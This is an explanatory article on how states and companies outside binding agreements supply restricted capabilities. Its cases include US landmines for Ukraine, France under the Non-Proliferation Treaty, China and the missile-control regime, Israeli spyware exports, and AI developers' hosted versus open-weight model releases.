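# Release of dangerous capabilities by developers outside binding restraint agreements

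## What it means to endorse a ban without being bound by it

Some states, scientists and companies agree that a dangerous weapon or technique should not spread, but have accepted no treaty, law or contract that obliges them to hold it back. The United States was in this position in 2024 over antipersonnel landmines. It has never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but in *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022) the Biden administration promised to stop exporting the mines and to work towards "ultimately acceding" to the treaty. In November 2024 President Biden nevertheless approved a shipment of the mines to Ukraine for its defence against Russia, as Mutalov reported in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (2024).

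Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear exports, missiles and cluster munitions. Scientists have faced them over experiments that their colleagues had agreed to pause, and AI companies over models that can help a user break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. These are all restricted capabilities, meaning weapons, techniques, research results or model abilities that, by some widely shared norm, should not spread freely. A state or company that has not accepted the relevant agreement is a non-party and is not legally bound by it. A non-party's promises may still have legal effect, depending on who made them and in what form.

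### Treaties, signatures and custom

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on treaties. Governments treat much of it as binding custom, including some that, like the United States, signed it but never ratified it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. For that consent to count, Article 35 requires that the parties intend the provision to bind the outside state and that the state accept the obligation expressly and in writing.

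The transfer of antipersonnel mines from the United States to Ukraine shows how a state outside a treaty can lawfully supply something that the recipient may not lawfully accept. The Mine Ban Treaty outlaws such transfers, but it binds only its parties, so the United States did not breach it by sending the mines. Ukraine had ratified the treaty in 2005. Landmine Monitor (2024), the research arm of the international campaign for the ban, concluded that Ukraine would be in wilful violation by receiving and using the mines, and Mutalov reached the same view. The general law on assisting another state's breach does not make the transfer unlawful either. Under the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, a state is responsible for such assistance only if the same act would have been unlawful for the assisting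 state.

For many treaties, a state signs first and becomes a party only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers generally take this to be a weaker duty than compliance, ruling out only acts that would make the treaty pointless or impossible to perform later. The duty also ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. The interval can last decades, as it did for the Marshall Islands, which signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and became a party only in 2025. The United States never signed, so Article 18 did not apply to its shipment.

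A treaty rule may still bind states that have not joined the treaty, because the same rule can exist separately as customary international law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* set out two elements of custom: a general practice among states, and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A state that gives up a weapon because the weapon is cruel, or because it loses little by abstaining, therefore does little to create a custom unless it also regards itself as legally obliged to abstain.

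The landmine ban has probably not reached this point. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties, and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes that many non-signatories observe the ban in practice. But the 35 states outside the treaty include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an agency report of November 2026. Human Rights Watch also counts 15 non-parties that produce antipersonnel mines or keep the option of doing so, and lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia among recent users. It would be hard to show that these states accept the ban as law.

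Even where a custom does form, a state can avoid being bound if it objects while the rule is still taking shape, makes the objection clear to other states and keeps it up. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The Commission treats this as exceptional, and leaves open how it applies to peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, from which no state may depart. Britain, France and the United States seem to have had this exception in mind in July 2017, when they declared that they would never join the new treaty banning nuclear weapons and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law.

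### When a public statement creates an obligation

A state can also bind itself without a treaty, by making a declaration in public. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests* (1974). Australia and New Zealand had each sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France had not joined the 1963 treaty that banned such tests. While the cases were pending, French officials made a series of statements, each a little firmer than the one before:

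- On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had made clear that the current round would be the last.
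- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. A questioner pointed out that the embassy's qualifying phrase was missing this time, and the minister confirmed that he had left it out.

Australia did not think this was enough. Its attorney-general told the Australian Senate in September that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice took a different view of France's statements as a whole. It held that a declaration, spoken or written, binds a state that makes it publicly and with an intent to be bound, even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. The Court based this rule on good faith. Other states may rely on the declaration and are entitled to require the state that made it to respect it. In its summary of the New Zealand case, the Court recorded that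 France had undertaken an obligation to hold no further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

The doctrine is narrower than this outcome suggests. The Court also said that statements by which a state limits its own freedom of action must be interpreted restrictively, and it is not obvious how a press conference, interpreted that way, could create a lasting legal obligation. The judges may have reached this result partly because they wanted a way to end the case. According to *Word Made Law*, a 1975 law journal comment, the Court chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal, and the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling.

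Later decisions kept the rule within limits. In 1986 a chamber of the Court declined to treat a press interview by Mali's head of state as a binding undertaking, in part because Mali and its neighbour Burkina Faso could have concluded a formal agreement. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) restated the rule, including the requirement that a declaration be in clear and specific terms. A state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created an obligation.

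By these standards the American landmine policy of 2022 was probably not a legal undertaking, although no court has ruled on this. The White House presented it as policy changes following a review, kept an exception for the Korean Peninsula, and described joining the treaty as a goal. The next administration changed the policy. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* recounts that in December 2025 the defence secretary signed a memorandum allowing the use of landmines in any conflict zone.

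### What can bind a company

The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, and the *Nuclear Tests* rule covers declarations by states, so neither applies to companies. A company that promises to withhold a dangerous product can be held to that promise, if at all, under national law.

Statutes constrain firms most directly. Export-control laws may forbid a firm to send certain equipment or software abroad without a government licence, regardless of what it has promised. A legislature can also penalise companies for breaking their own written rules, as California did in 2025 for the largest AI developers.

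Contracts have a narrower reach. If a developer agrees with a customer or a government agency to restrict access to a product, the other party can sue for breach, but members of the public generally cannot. Licence terms usually constrain the user, not the developer. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2, for example, prohibited users from developing weapons with the model, but Meta remained free to offer later models on different terms.

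Consumer-protection law is perhaps the most likely way for a promise to become legally enforceable. In the United States, federal law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decisions. In 2011 the Commission charged Facebook with breaking its published privacy promises. Facebook settled, and in 2019 the Commission obtained a $5 billion penalty for violations of the settlement order. This law fits promises about dangerous capabilities less well. A developer's pledge to withhold a more dangerous model may not have influenced a customer's choice of chatbot, and the people whom that model puts at risk may not be customers.

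A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no regulator or court can enforce unless a statute, contract, licence or consumer law also applies. The safety pledges that AI companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit are an example. A company that breaks such a promise may still lose staff, customers or a government's goodwill, but it can decide for itself whether to risk those losses.

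### Transfer, release and the possibility of taking something back

A promise of restraint may cover some ways of supplying a capability but not others. A transfer hands a restricted capability to a chosen recipient, as when the United States supplied the mines to Ukraine. The supplier can ask for assurances about how the recipient will use it. A release makes the capability available to the public or to any paying customer, as when a scientist publishes a method in a journal, so the supplier no longer chooses who gets it.

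A decision to supply mines is also easier to limit afterwards than a decision to publish a method. A government cannot easily recover mines it has delivered, but their number is finite and it can cancel the next shipment. Readers can copy a published method without limit, and a retraction will not make them forget it.

For AI models, reversibility depends mostly on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. With hosted access, as with ChatGPT, the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI receives each question, can filter it and the answer, and can close the user's account. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025, people could run the model on their own machines without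 any connection to DeepSeek, which had no way to delete their copies. They could also modify the model, for instance by training it further to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Hosted access is only partly reversible. A developer can switch off a model at once, but it cannot recover attack code or instructions that a user has already saved. A developer that lets anyone with a credit card use a model has released it, even if it only hosts the model and can still end access. Giving the weights to a single partner is a transfer, but it becomes irreversible in practice if the partner leaks them.

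### Reasons for staying outside

Some actors support a norm but want an exception to it. The United States wanted one for the Korean Peninsula, and Landmine Monitor recounts that it had already tried and failed to secure one for self-destructing mines during the negotiation of the Mine Ban Treaty. An actor that wants an exception can still show considerable restraint elsewhere. The United States, for example, had prohibited exports of antipersonnel mines since 1992.

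Others distrust verification. The United States had conducted no nuclear test since 1992, but its Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions.

Fear that rivals will not comply is a less stable basis for restraint, since it can also push out states that have already joined. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012 and has since withdrawn, as have Poland and the three Baltic states. All five cited the Russian threat. allAfrica's *Le retour des mines antipersonnel dans les guerres inquiète* quotes Roman Kostenko, who chairs the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, as saying in 2025 that Ukraine could not remain bound by restrictions when its enemy had none.

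Finally, some actors were never invited to take part. Seven Western-aligned governments negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, a set of common export rules. China later promised to follow those rules but had no part in writing them. Companies are always in this position with treaties, because only states and international organisations can join them.

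## Declaring that one will act as if bound

A state outside an agreement can become an adherent by announcing that it will follow the rules anyway. France did this in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and China in the early 1990s with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Israel applies the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement to its exports of arms and surveillance software, though it is not one of the 42 states that coordinate controls on such exports through the arrangement.

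Events then followed a similar course. The outsider declared that it would follow the rules and decided for itself what they required. It later approved exports that other governments thought dangerous or forbidden. Outside pressure or rewards, usually from the United States, then determined how far it changed its policy.

### France and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the treaty, states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to hand such weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other states promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so it would have joined as a nuclear-weapon state.

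On 12 June 1968 France's delegate, Armand Bérard, told the United Nations General Assembly that France would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the real issue was nuclear disarmament. He added that France, like everyone else, did not want atomic weapons to spread, and would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it", according to an internal note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968). The foreign minister took the same line that September in *Letter from Michel Debré to France's diplomatic representatives* (1968), objecting that the treaty left existing arsenals alone.

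Other governments seemed content with this. The ministry's note records that the nuclear powers welcomed the promise, and according to Hansard (1968), the British parliamentary record, a minister told the House of Commons about it a week later. But France had not specified what the promise covered. A diplomatic telegram described by NonPro Archive, an online collection on non-proliferation, reports the French ambassador's answers to questions about safeguards. He said that he could give no official view in advance on Article III, the safeguards article, and that France would not accept inspections of its own facilities.

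That refusal was compatible with the pledge, since the treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. The pledge restricted France rather little. In 1969 a British minister, Fred Mulley, pointed out that a nuclear power would not face the restrictions that applied to other states, according to Hansard's *Non-Proliferation Treaty*. France also avoided one duty of members, since Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and Bérard had spoken only about the spread of weapons.

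Civilian exports were more difficult. Article III allows a party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes, as long as the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not forbid the sale of any type of civilian plant. Suppliers in the 1970s read it as also allowing sales to states outside the treaty, even those that kept their other nuclear sites closed to inspectors.

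France made three controversial deals within these limits. In 1975 it agreed to supply Iraq with a large research reactor, Osirak, designed to run on uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, which can also be used in weapons. Iraq was a party to the treaty and accepted inspections.

The other two deals were for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. South Korea, which had ratified the treaty in April 1975, ordered a small plant from the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. Pakistan had ordered a larger one from the same firm in 1974, a few months after India tested a nuclear device. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, but in March 1976 it signed an agreement with France and the IAEA that put the plant under safeguards.

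A party to the treaty could have made all three sales. West Germany made a very similar deal in June 1975, weeks after ratifying, agreeing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was then outside the treaty. The United States objected to such deals because inspectors can report that plutonium is missing but cannot stop a government from expelling them and keeping the plant.

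The South Korean order ended in early 1976 under pressure from the United States, which guaranteed South Korea's security and was helping to finance its power reactors. In France, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing set up a council on foreign nuclear policy in September 1976, and in December his government announced that it would authorise no further exports of industrial reprocessing plants. It kept the Pakistani contract until 1978, when it proposed a different design that would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew. By then French engineers had reportedly handed over most of the plans.

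France kept its contract with Iraq. It offered a less enriched fuel, which Iraq turned down, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981.

After 1976, France's rule on reprocessing plants was stricter than anything in the treaty. American pressure was one reason for the change. Another was probably the talks among the main nuclear suppliers, which began in London in 1975 and produced common export guidelines. France was a full participant in these talks while it remained outside the treaty.

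In June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that this left China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council still outside the treaty. China joined in March 1992, and France followed on 3 August. NonPro Archive's *France Signed the NPT* (1992) attributes France's long delay to a principle of equity and a wish for an independent foreign policy. Joining changed little in France's export practice, but it obliged France to negotiate on disarmament and gave it a place at the treaty's five-yearly review conferences.

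### China and the missile regime

The MTCR is a much looser arrangement than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It consists of export guidelines and an annex of controlled items. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the United States Congress, stresses that the regime is not an international agreement and has no legal authority. Members follow it by choice, so members and adherents differ less than they would under a treaty.

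The guidelines are strictest about Category I, which covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Members are to refuse these exports in almost every case, under a "strong presumption" of denial. A simple, early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and a range of 300 km is enough to matter in a regional war. Category II covers components, materials and less capable systems, which members may export after considering each case.

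The advertised range of China's M-11 missile was usually given as about 280 km with an 800 kg payload, 20 km short of the 300 km line. But it flies further with a lighter load, because it is moving faster when its engine burns out. Over such distances, range grows roughly with the square of that speed, so the M-11 needed only about 3.5 per cent more speed to reach 300 km (the square root of 300/280 is about 1.035). Cutting the payload from 800 kg to 500 kg would increase its speed by far more than that.

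The United States therefore wanted to judge missiles by their "inherent capability". The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that a missile is covered if it could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg over 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload the maker has demonstrated or advertised. Without this test, an exporter could stay within the rules by quoting the range for a heavy warhead, and the buyer could then fit a lighter one.

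Kan's chronology shows how the two governments dealt with each other for a decade:

| American finding or sanctions | Chinese promise | American response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991: sanctions on two exporters over sales to Pakistan | November 1991 and February 1992: to abide by the MTCR | March 1992: waiver |
| August 1993: sanctions on the aerospace ministry and related bodies over M-11 technology for Pakistan | October 1994: no exports of ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of 300 km with 500 kg | November 1994: waiver |
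| November 2000: finding of transfers to Pakistan, including complete M-11s, and to Iran | November 2000: no help with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and a public control list | November 2000: waiver, and renewed processing of satellite licences |
| September 2001: sanctions on one exporter over sales to Pakistan | August 2002: publication of the control list | No waiver |

The first promise did not last long. According to Kan, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, eight months after the waiver. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan that September, though it could be read as retaliation for the sale.

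The United States took eight years to make a formal finding that complete missiles had reached Pakistan. Its 1993 sanctions were for related equipment, which carries lighter penalties. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher later said that the law required high confidence and that officials had insisted on strong evidence because sanctions had serious foreign-policy and economic consequences (briefing reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy, *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, 2000). So for several years China's exporters faced little penalty for the most serious transfer.

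On its face, the 1994 promise was stricter than the MTCR. China accepted the inherent-capability test and agreed not to export any missiles that met it, whereas MTCR members accept only a strong presumption against such exports. Scherr (1994), in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the commitment "not ambiguous". Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, thought it an important step, but observed that the United States had again accepted a promise in return for lifting sanctions imposed over the sale of missile technology to Pakistan.

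The promise was ambiguous because it dealt with complete missiles and left out the parts and production technology that Pakistan also wanted. In 1996 a State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both the MTCR's guidelines and its annex. But four years later a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the annex. This was a large exception, because the annex is the list of controlled components.

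The statement of November 2000 was meant to close the gap. China said that it had no intention of assisting "in any way" any country in developing ballistic missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. It promised to publish a control list that included components and dual-use items, to require a licence for every listed export, and to take special caution with exports to countries developing such missiles. In return, the United States waived the sanctions for past Chinese sales and resumed work on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. It still imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, although Boucher admitted these would have very limited economic effect.

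China still interpreted the new promise for itself. In the first months of 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. China treated contracts signed before November 2000 as exempt, and in February 2002 the American national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, asked it to end that exemption. The regulations China published that August did not contain the strong presumption against exporting complete missiles.

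China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it. Some Americans had argued that China would cooperate more readily if it helped to write the rules. Opponents replied that membership would give China access to intelligence, shield it from some American sanctions and allow it to block decisions. China's record and doubts about its enforcement strengthened the opponents' case, and China has still not joined.

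By 2006 several Chinese companies, including the arms manufacturer NORINCO, were seeking American training in export controls, which Kan takes as a sign that sanctions had hurt their business. But the supply of components continued. Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea* reports an April 2026 State Department finding that "entities in China" were the main source of a range of goods and technology for Iran's ballistic missile programme. The phrase covers private traders as well as state companies, so the finding does not show that the Chinese government approved the sales.

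### What American law gives an adherent

Adherence has practical benefits under American law. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* penalises a foreign company that knowingly supplies MTCR-listed items to a missile programme in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". For Category II items, the United States refuses the company missile-related licences and government contracts for two years. For Category I items, it refuses all government contracts and all licences for military goods for at least two years. It also bans imports from the company if the sale contributed substantially to a missile programme.

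The U.S. Code uses "adherent" more broadly than usual. The term covers members of the Missile Technology Control Regime and non-member states that control missile technology by the regime's standards under an international understanding with the United States. A non-member state that only announces unilaterally that it will follow those standards does not qualify.

A state with this status gains three things:

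- The United States does not penalise an export that the adherent's own laws authorise, unless the exporter obtained the authorisation by fraud.
- Foreign companies can sell missile technology to buyers in the adherent country without facing these sanctions.
- If an adherent prosecutes one of its companies, or clears it, the United States holds back or ends its own sanctions. The president must first certify to Congress that the enforcement was comprehensive and satisfactory, or that the finding of innocence was well founded.

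This in effect lets the adherent's government judge its own exports. Congress became less comfortable with that, and in 1999 it tightened the definition of an adherent for understandings concluded after 1 January 2000. The other state must now either agree specifically not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries, or accept that the United States may still impose sanctions despite the exemption. Whenever the United States acts to make a country an adherent, the president must send Congress the terms, and the intelligence services must report any suspect exports by that country in the previous two years.

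China did not get this protection. In 1994 the State Department said that a comprehensive agreement, under which China would follow the current guidelines and annex, could spare it future sanctions, but called the joint statement only a first step. Any new sale of the same kind would still trigger the law. In 2000 Boucher likewise said that the waiver did not cover future transfers.

The law was also unusually hard on China because, for countries with non-market economies, it defines the sanctioned "person" to include all government activity affecting missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. So when the United States penalised a single Chinese exporter in September 2001, it stopped satellite exports to all of China for two years. The rule's breadth gave the American government considerable leverage but could also make the rule awkward to use. In 2003 an import ban prompted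 by NORINCO's sales might have affected an estimated $12 billion of other Chinese goods. The Bush administration waived the ban for those other goods, renewed the waiver several times and made it permanent in 2007. Kan notes that the administration pointed to no new Chinese cooperation in return.

### Israel and surveillance software

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its 2007 export-control law and the orders made under it draw on the Arrangement's lists. In 2013 the members added to those lists systems for operating "intrusion software", which gets into a phone or computer while evading its defences, and Israel adopted the change. In 2016 its defence ministry proposed wider controls than the members had agreed on, but dropped the plan after companies objected.

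The lists determine which products need a licence, but each member decides for itself who may buy them. Israel could therefore apply the lists faithfully and still license sales that other governments found alarming.

The best-known case is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. Pegasus can enter a smartphone without the owner doing anything and give an operator access to calls, files, messages, the microphone and the camera (Jacobs, *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*). Israeli law generally requires one licence to market such a product abroad and another to export it. The defence ministry licensed Pegasus for sale to government agencies in dozens of countries, on the buyers' assurance that they would use it against terrorism and serious crime. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had also used the licences to win diplomatic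 favour, and that Mexico and Panama had shifted their UN votes towards Israel after gaining access to Pegasus.

In July 2021, news organisations working with Amnesty International published evidence that customers had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. That November, the United States put NSO and a second Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). American companies now needed a licence to supply NSO with technology, and they were unlikely to get one.

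Israel tightened its rules within weeks. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in late November 2021 that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In December the ministry revised the assurance that buyers must sign. It now defined terrorism and serious crime more narrowly, stated that expressing an opinion or criticising a government was neither, and warned that Israel could restrict or disconnect a system if the buyer misused it. The Wassenaar lists had not changed, so the scandal and the American blacklisting are much more likely explanations.

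The American restrictions were still in place in 2026. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, found in March that NSO remained on the Entity List after spending at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. The Trump administration had not been much more receptive than its predecessor. In May 2025 officials told reporters that the administration would not seek NSO's removal from the list or rescind a Biden-era order that effectively bars the US government from buying Pegasus (Stars and Stripes, 2025). NSO has since acquired American owners and a new chairman, David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel who hopes to sell to American police forces.

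The pressure has also affected other Israeli firms. In JNS's *How the US precipitated Israel's offensive cyber collapse*, unnamed executives describe the United States revoking the visas of dozens of spyware employees and their families, and say that NSO and Candiru are losing customers and staff. The article strongly opposes the American measures, and the executives have an interest in stressing the damage.

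Israel is meanwhile speeding up its own licensing system. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee approved the first stage of a reform that shortens the wait for marketing licences and prepares for wider exemptions, according to The Tribune's *Knesset panel approves first phase of defence export licensing reform*. JNS's *Israel says defense export approval times cut* (2026) reports about 16,000 applications for marketing licences and 5,900 for export licences since the beginning of 2026. These figures cover all defence exports, so they do not show how many spyware sales the ministry approved or refused.

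There has been some enforcement. NEWSru.co.il's *Компании кибербезопасности Ability предъявлены обвинения в нарушении правил оборонного экспорта* (2026) reported that Israeli prosecutors charged the surveillance company Ability and two of its officers in June 2026 with breaking the defence export rules. Polish investigators found that NSO had kept technical access to the surveillance system used in Poland, but could not tell whether the company had looked at intercepted data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poland questions Israeli spyware security, expands cooperation with Turkey*. Such access could help a supplier cut off a customer who breaks an assurance, but it also gives the customer a reason to buy elsewhere.

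### Adherence compared with membership

China's behaviour in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did admit it, is some of the best evidence that adherence can be as good as membership. The group requires buyers to accept inspections at all their declared nuclear sites, which Pakistan does not do, but it exempts contracts that predate a supplier's membership. China signed a contract for a second power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, on 5 May 2004, and the group admitted China on 28 May. China later agreed to build two more reactors there, which it said were based on a 2003 agreement. American officials called this inconsistent with China's obligations, but construction went ahead. China had used the same argument about old contracts to defend its missile exports as an outsider, so membership did not stop it from reading the rules in its own favour.

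Italy, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence in 2015 to export to dozens of countries. It withdrew the licence in 2016, after leaked documents showed that the company had sold to repressive governments. Israel might well have licensed Pegasus in much the same way if it had been a member.

China's missile pledges also seem to have had some effect on the most visible exports. Kan describes a shift from hardware to more ambiguous technical help. The shift was not complete. Newsweek reported in 2014 that Saudi Arabia had bought Chinese DF-21 missiles in 2007, apparently with American acquiescence. Sanctions and Pakistan's growing ability to build its own missiles may also explain the shift as much as the pledges do.

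An adherent is still left out of some of the MTCR's procedures. Members tell one another which exports they have refused, and consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down. An outsider may approve the same sale without knowing about the refusal. Members also have to explain disputed sales to their partners at regular meetings, while China mostly had to explain its sales to the United States.

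A bilateral promise is also easier to use as a bargaining chip. In July 2000, according to press reports that Kan cites, China warned that it would continue missile proliferation if the United States provided missile defences to Taiwan. A member of a multilateral agreement can make threats too, but it would be making them to the whole group.

It is hard to say how much of the difference in conduct is due to membership itself. The MTCR admits states only if every existing member agrees, and it turned China away when Chinese exports were already in dispute. Members would probably have better records on average even if joining did not change their behavior.

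An adherent can gain a lot, as India did, but may still not be admitted to every group whose guidelines it follows. In 2005 India promised the United States that it would follow the guidelines of the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections, so members could sell it reactors and fuel although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MTCR admitted India in 2016, but the suppliers' group, where China has a say, still has not.

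## Making exceptions to one's own transfer ban

The United States has not joined the treaty banning landmines or the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area. It restricted its own exports of both weapons, but the Biden administration waived those restrictions in 2023 and 2024 to arm Ukraine. Because the United States had written these rules itself, it did not need any other government's consent to waive them.

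### Landmine policy from 1992 to 2022

Between 1969 and 1992 the United States exported more than 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Deminers in at least 28 countries have reported clearing American mines. Congress imposed a moratorium on exports on 23 October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and later extended it several times.

The export ban outlasted several changes in the rules for American forces. These rules distinguish between persistent mines, which can stay active for decades, and non-persistent ones. A non-persistent mine has a timer that should blow it up within hours or days. If the timer fails, the battery runs down and the fuse stops working. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces the changes up to 2024:

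| President | Use by American forces | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–1998 | Persistent mines only in Korea's demilitarised zone | Goal of joining in 2006 |
| George W. Bush, 2004 | Persistent mines only in that zone until 2010, then nowhere | Rejected |
| Obama, 2014 | No mines outside the Korean Peninsula | Goal of joining eventually |
| Trump, 2020 | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a senior commander approves | Rejected |
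| Biden, 2022 | No mines outside the Korean Peninsula | Goal of joining eventually |

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that the 2014 and 2022 policies were nearly identical. Both included a promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits. Biden's policy also ruled out exporting mines, except for detecting, removing or destroying mines.

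The United States exported no antipersonnel mines under any of these policies until November 2024, when the Biden administration made the first known exports in 32 years even though its own written policy forbade them. During the 2020 election campaign, Biden had criticised Trump for a looser policy that allowed non-persistent mines.

### The landmine exception for Ukraine

The administration announced a first delivery of mines on 20 November 2024 and a second on 2 December. Officials told Human Rights Watch that the first delivery included three types of mine. One type comes in artillery shells that each hold 36 mines. These mines throw out tripwires when they land and should destroy themselves after 4 or 48 hours, depending on the model. The administration did not disclose how many mines it sent.

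On 3 December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the transfers as a "limited exception" to a policy that otherwise continued. The administration published no cap on the number of mines and no end date for the exception.

It is less clear whether the moratorium was still in force. As Congress wrote it in 1992, the moratorium covered military aid as well as sales, so if still in force it would have applied to a gift of mines. Landmine Monitor's *United States* describes a statutory ban that has continued since 1992 through multi-year extensions. But the most recent extension that Human Rights Watch cites, from December 2007, ran only until 2014.

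The moratorium had probably lapsed. The administration publicly defended the transfers as an exception to its policy and did not announce a waiver of any statute. If Congress had not renewed the ban after 2014, Biden needed only to depart from his own policy, which a president can do at any time without a vote or a formal finding.

The United States is bound by a weaker agreement, the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, which restricts the use and transfer of mines. The Protocol permits mines scattered by aircraft or artillery if they reliably destroy or deactivate themselves, so sending non-persistent mines was compatible with it in principle.

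Biden's policy lasted about a year after the exception. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that President Trump had rescinded it. The department's interim rules lift the geographic limits, stop the destruction of usable stocks, and let senior commanders approve non-persistent mines. They keep the commitment not to use persistent mines. Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days.

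The interim rules bar the department from transferring landmines "except as provided for under U.S. law". If the moratorium has lapsed, this restriction adds little to the ordinary law on arms exports. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it was unclear whether Trump had continued the deliveries to Ukraine.

American forces may since have used mines themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that an investigation by the research group Bellingcat suggested the United States had dropped mines in Iran. The White House would not comment. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes Landmine Monitor describing them as antivehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

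### A transfer that put the recipient in breach

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine had asked for the mines and was already making its own, and President Volodymyr Zelensky called them essential. Nine days after the first announcement, Ukraine's delegation told the treaty's review conference that the country remained committed to the treaty and to complying with it.

Ukraine could not end its obligations by withdrawing from the treaty, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it would suspend the treaty's operation during the war. The treaty contains no provision for suspension, and at a meeting that December the other parties affirmed that it does not allow one. According to Abramson, Ukraine did not attend the meeting.

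Biden's 2022 policy would have prevented this if he had kept to it. The United States had promised not to help others do what the treaty prohibited, which meant respecting its partners' obligations even though it did not share them. By sending the mines, the United States helped a treaty member do what that member had promised never to do.

Ukraine, Russia and the United States have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so it did not bar the United States from sending cluster munitions or Ukraine from receiving them. The obstacle to the transfer was an American statute.

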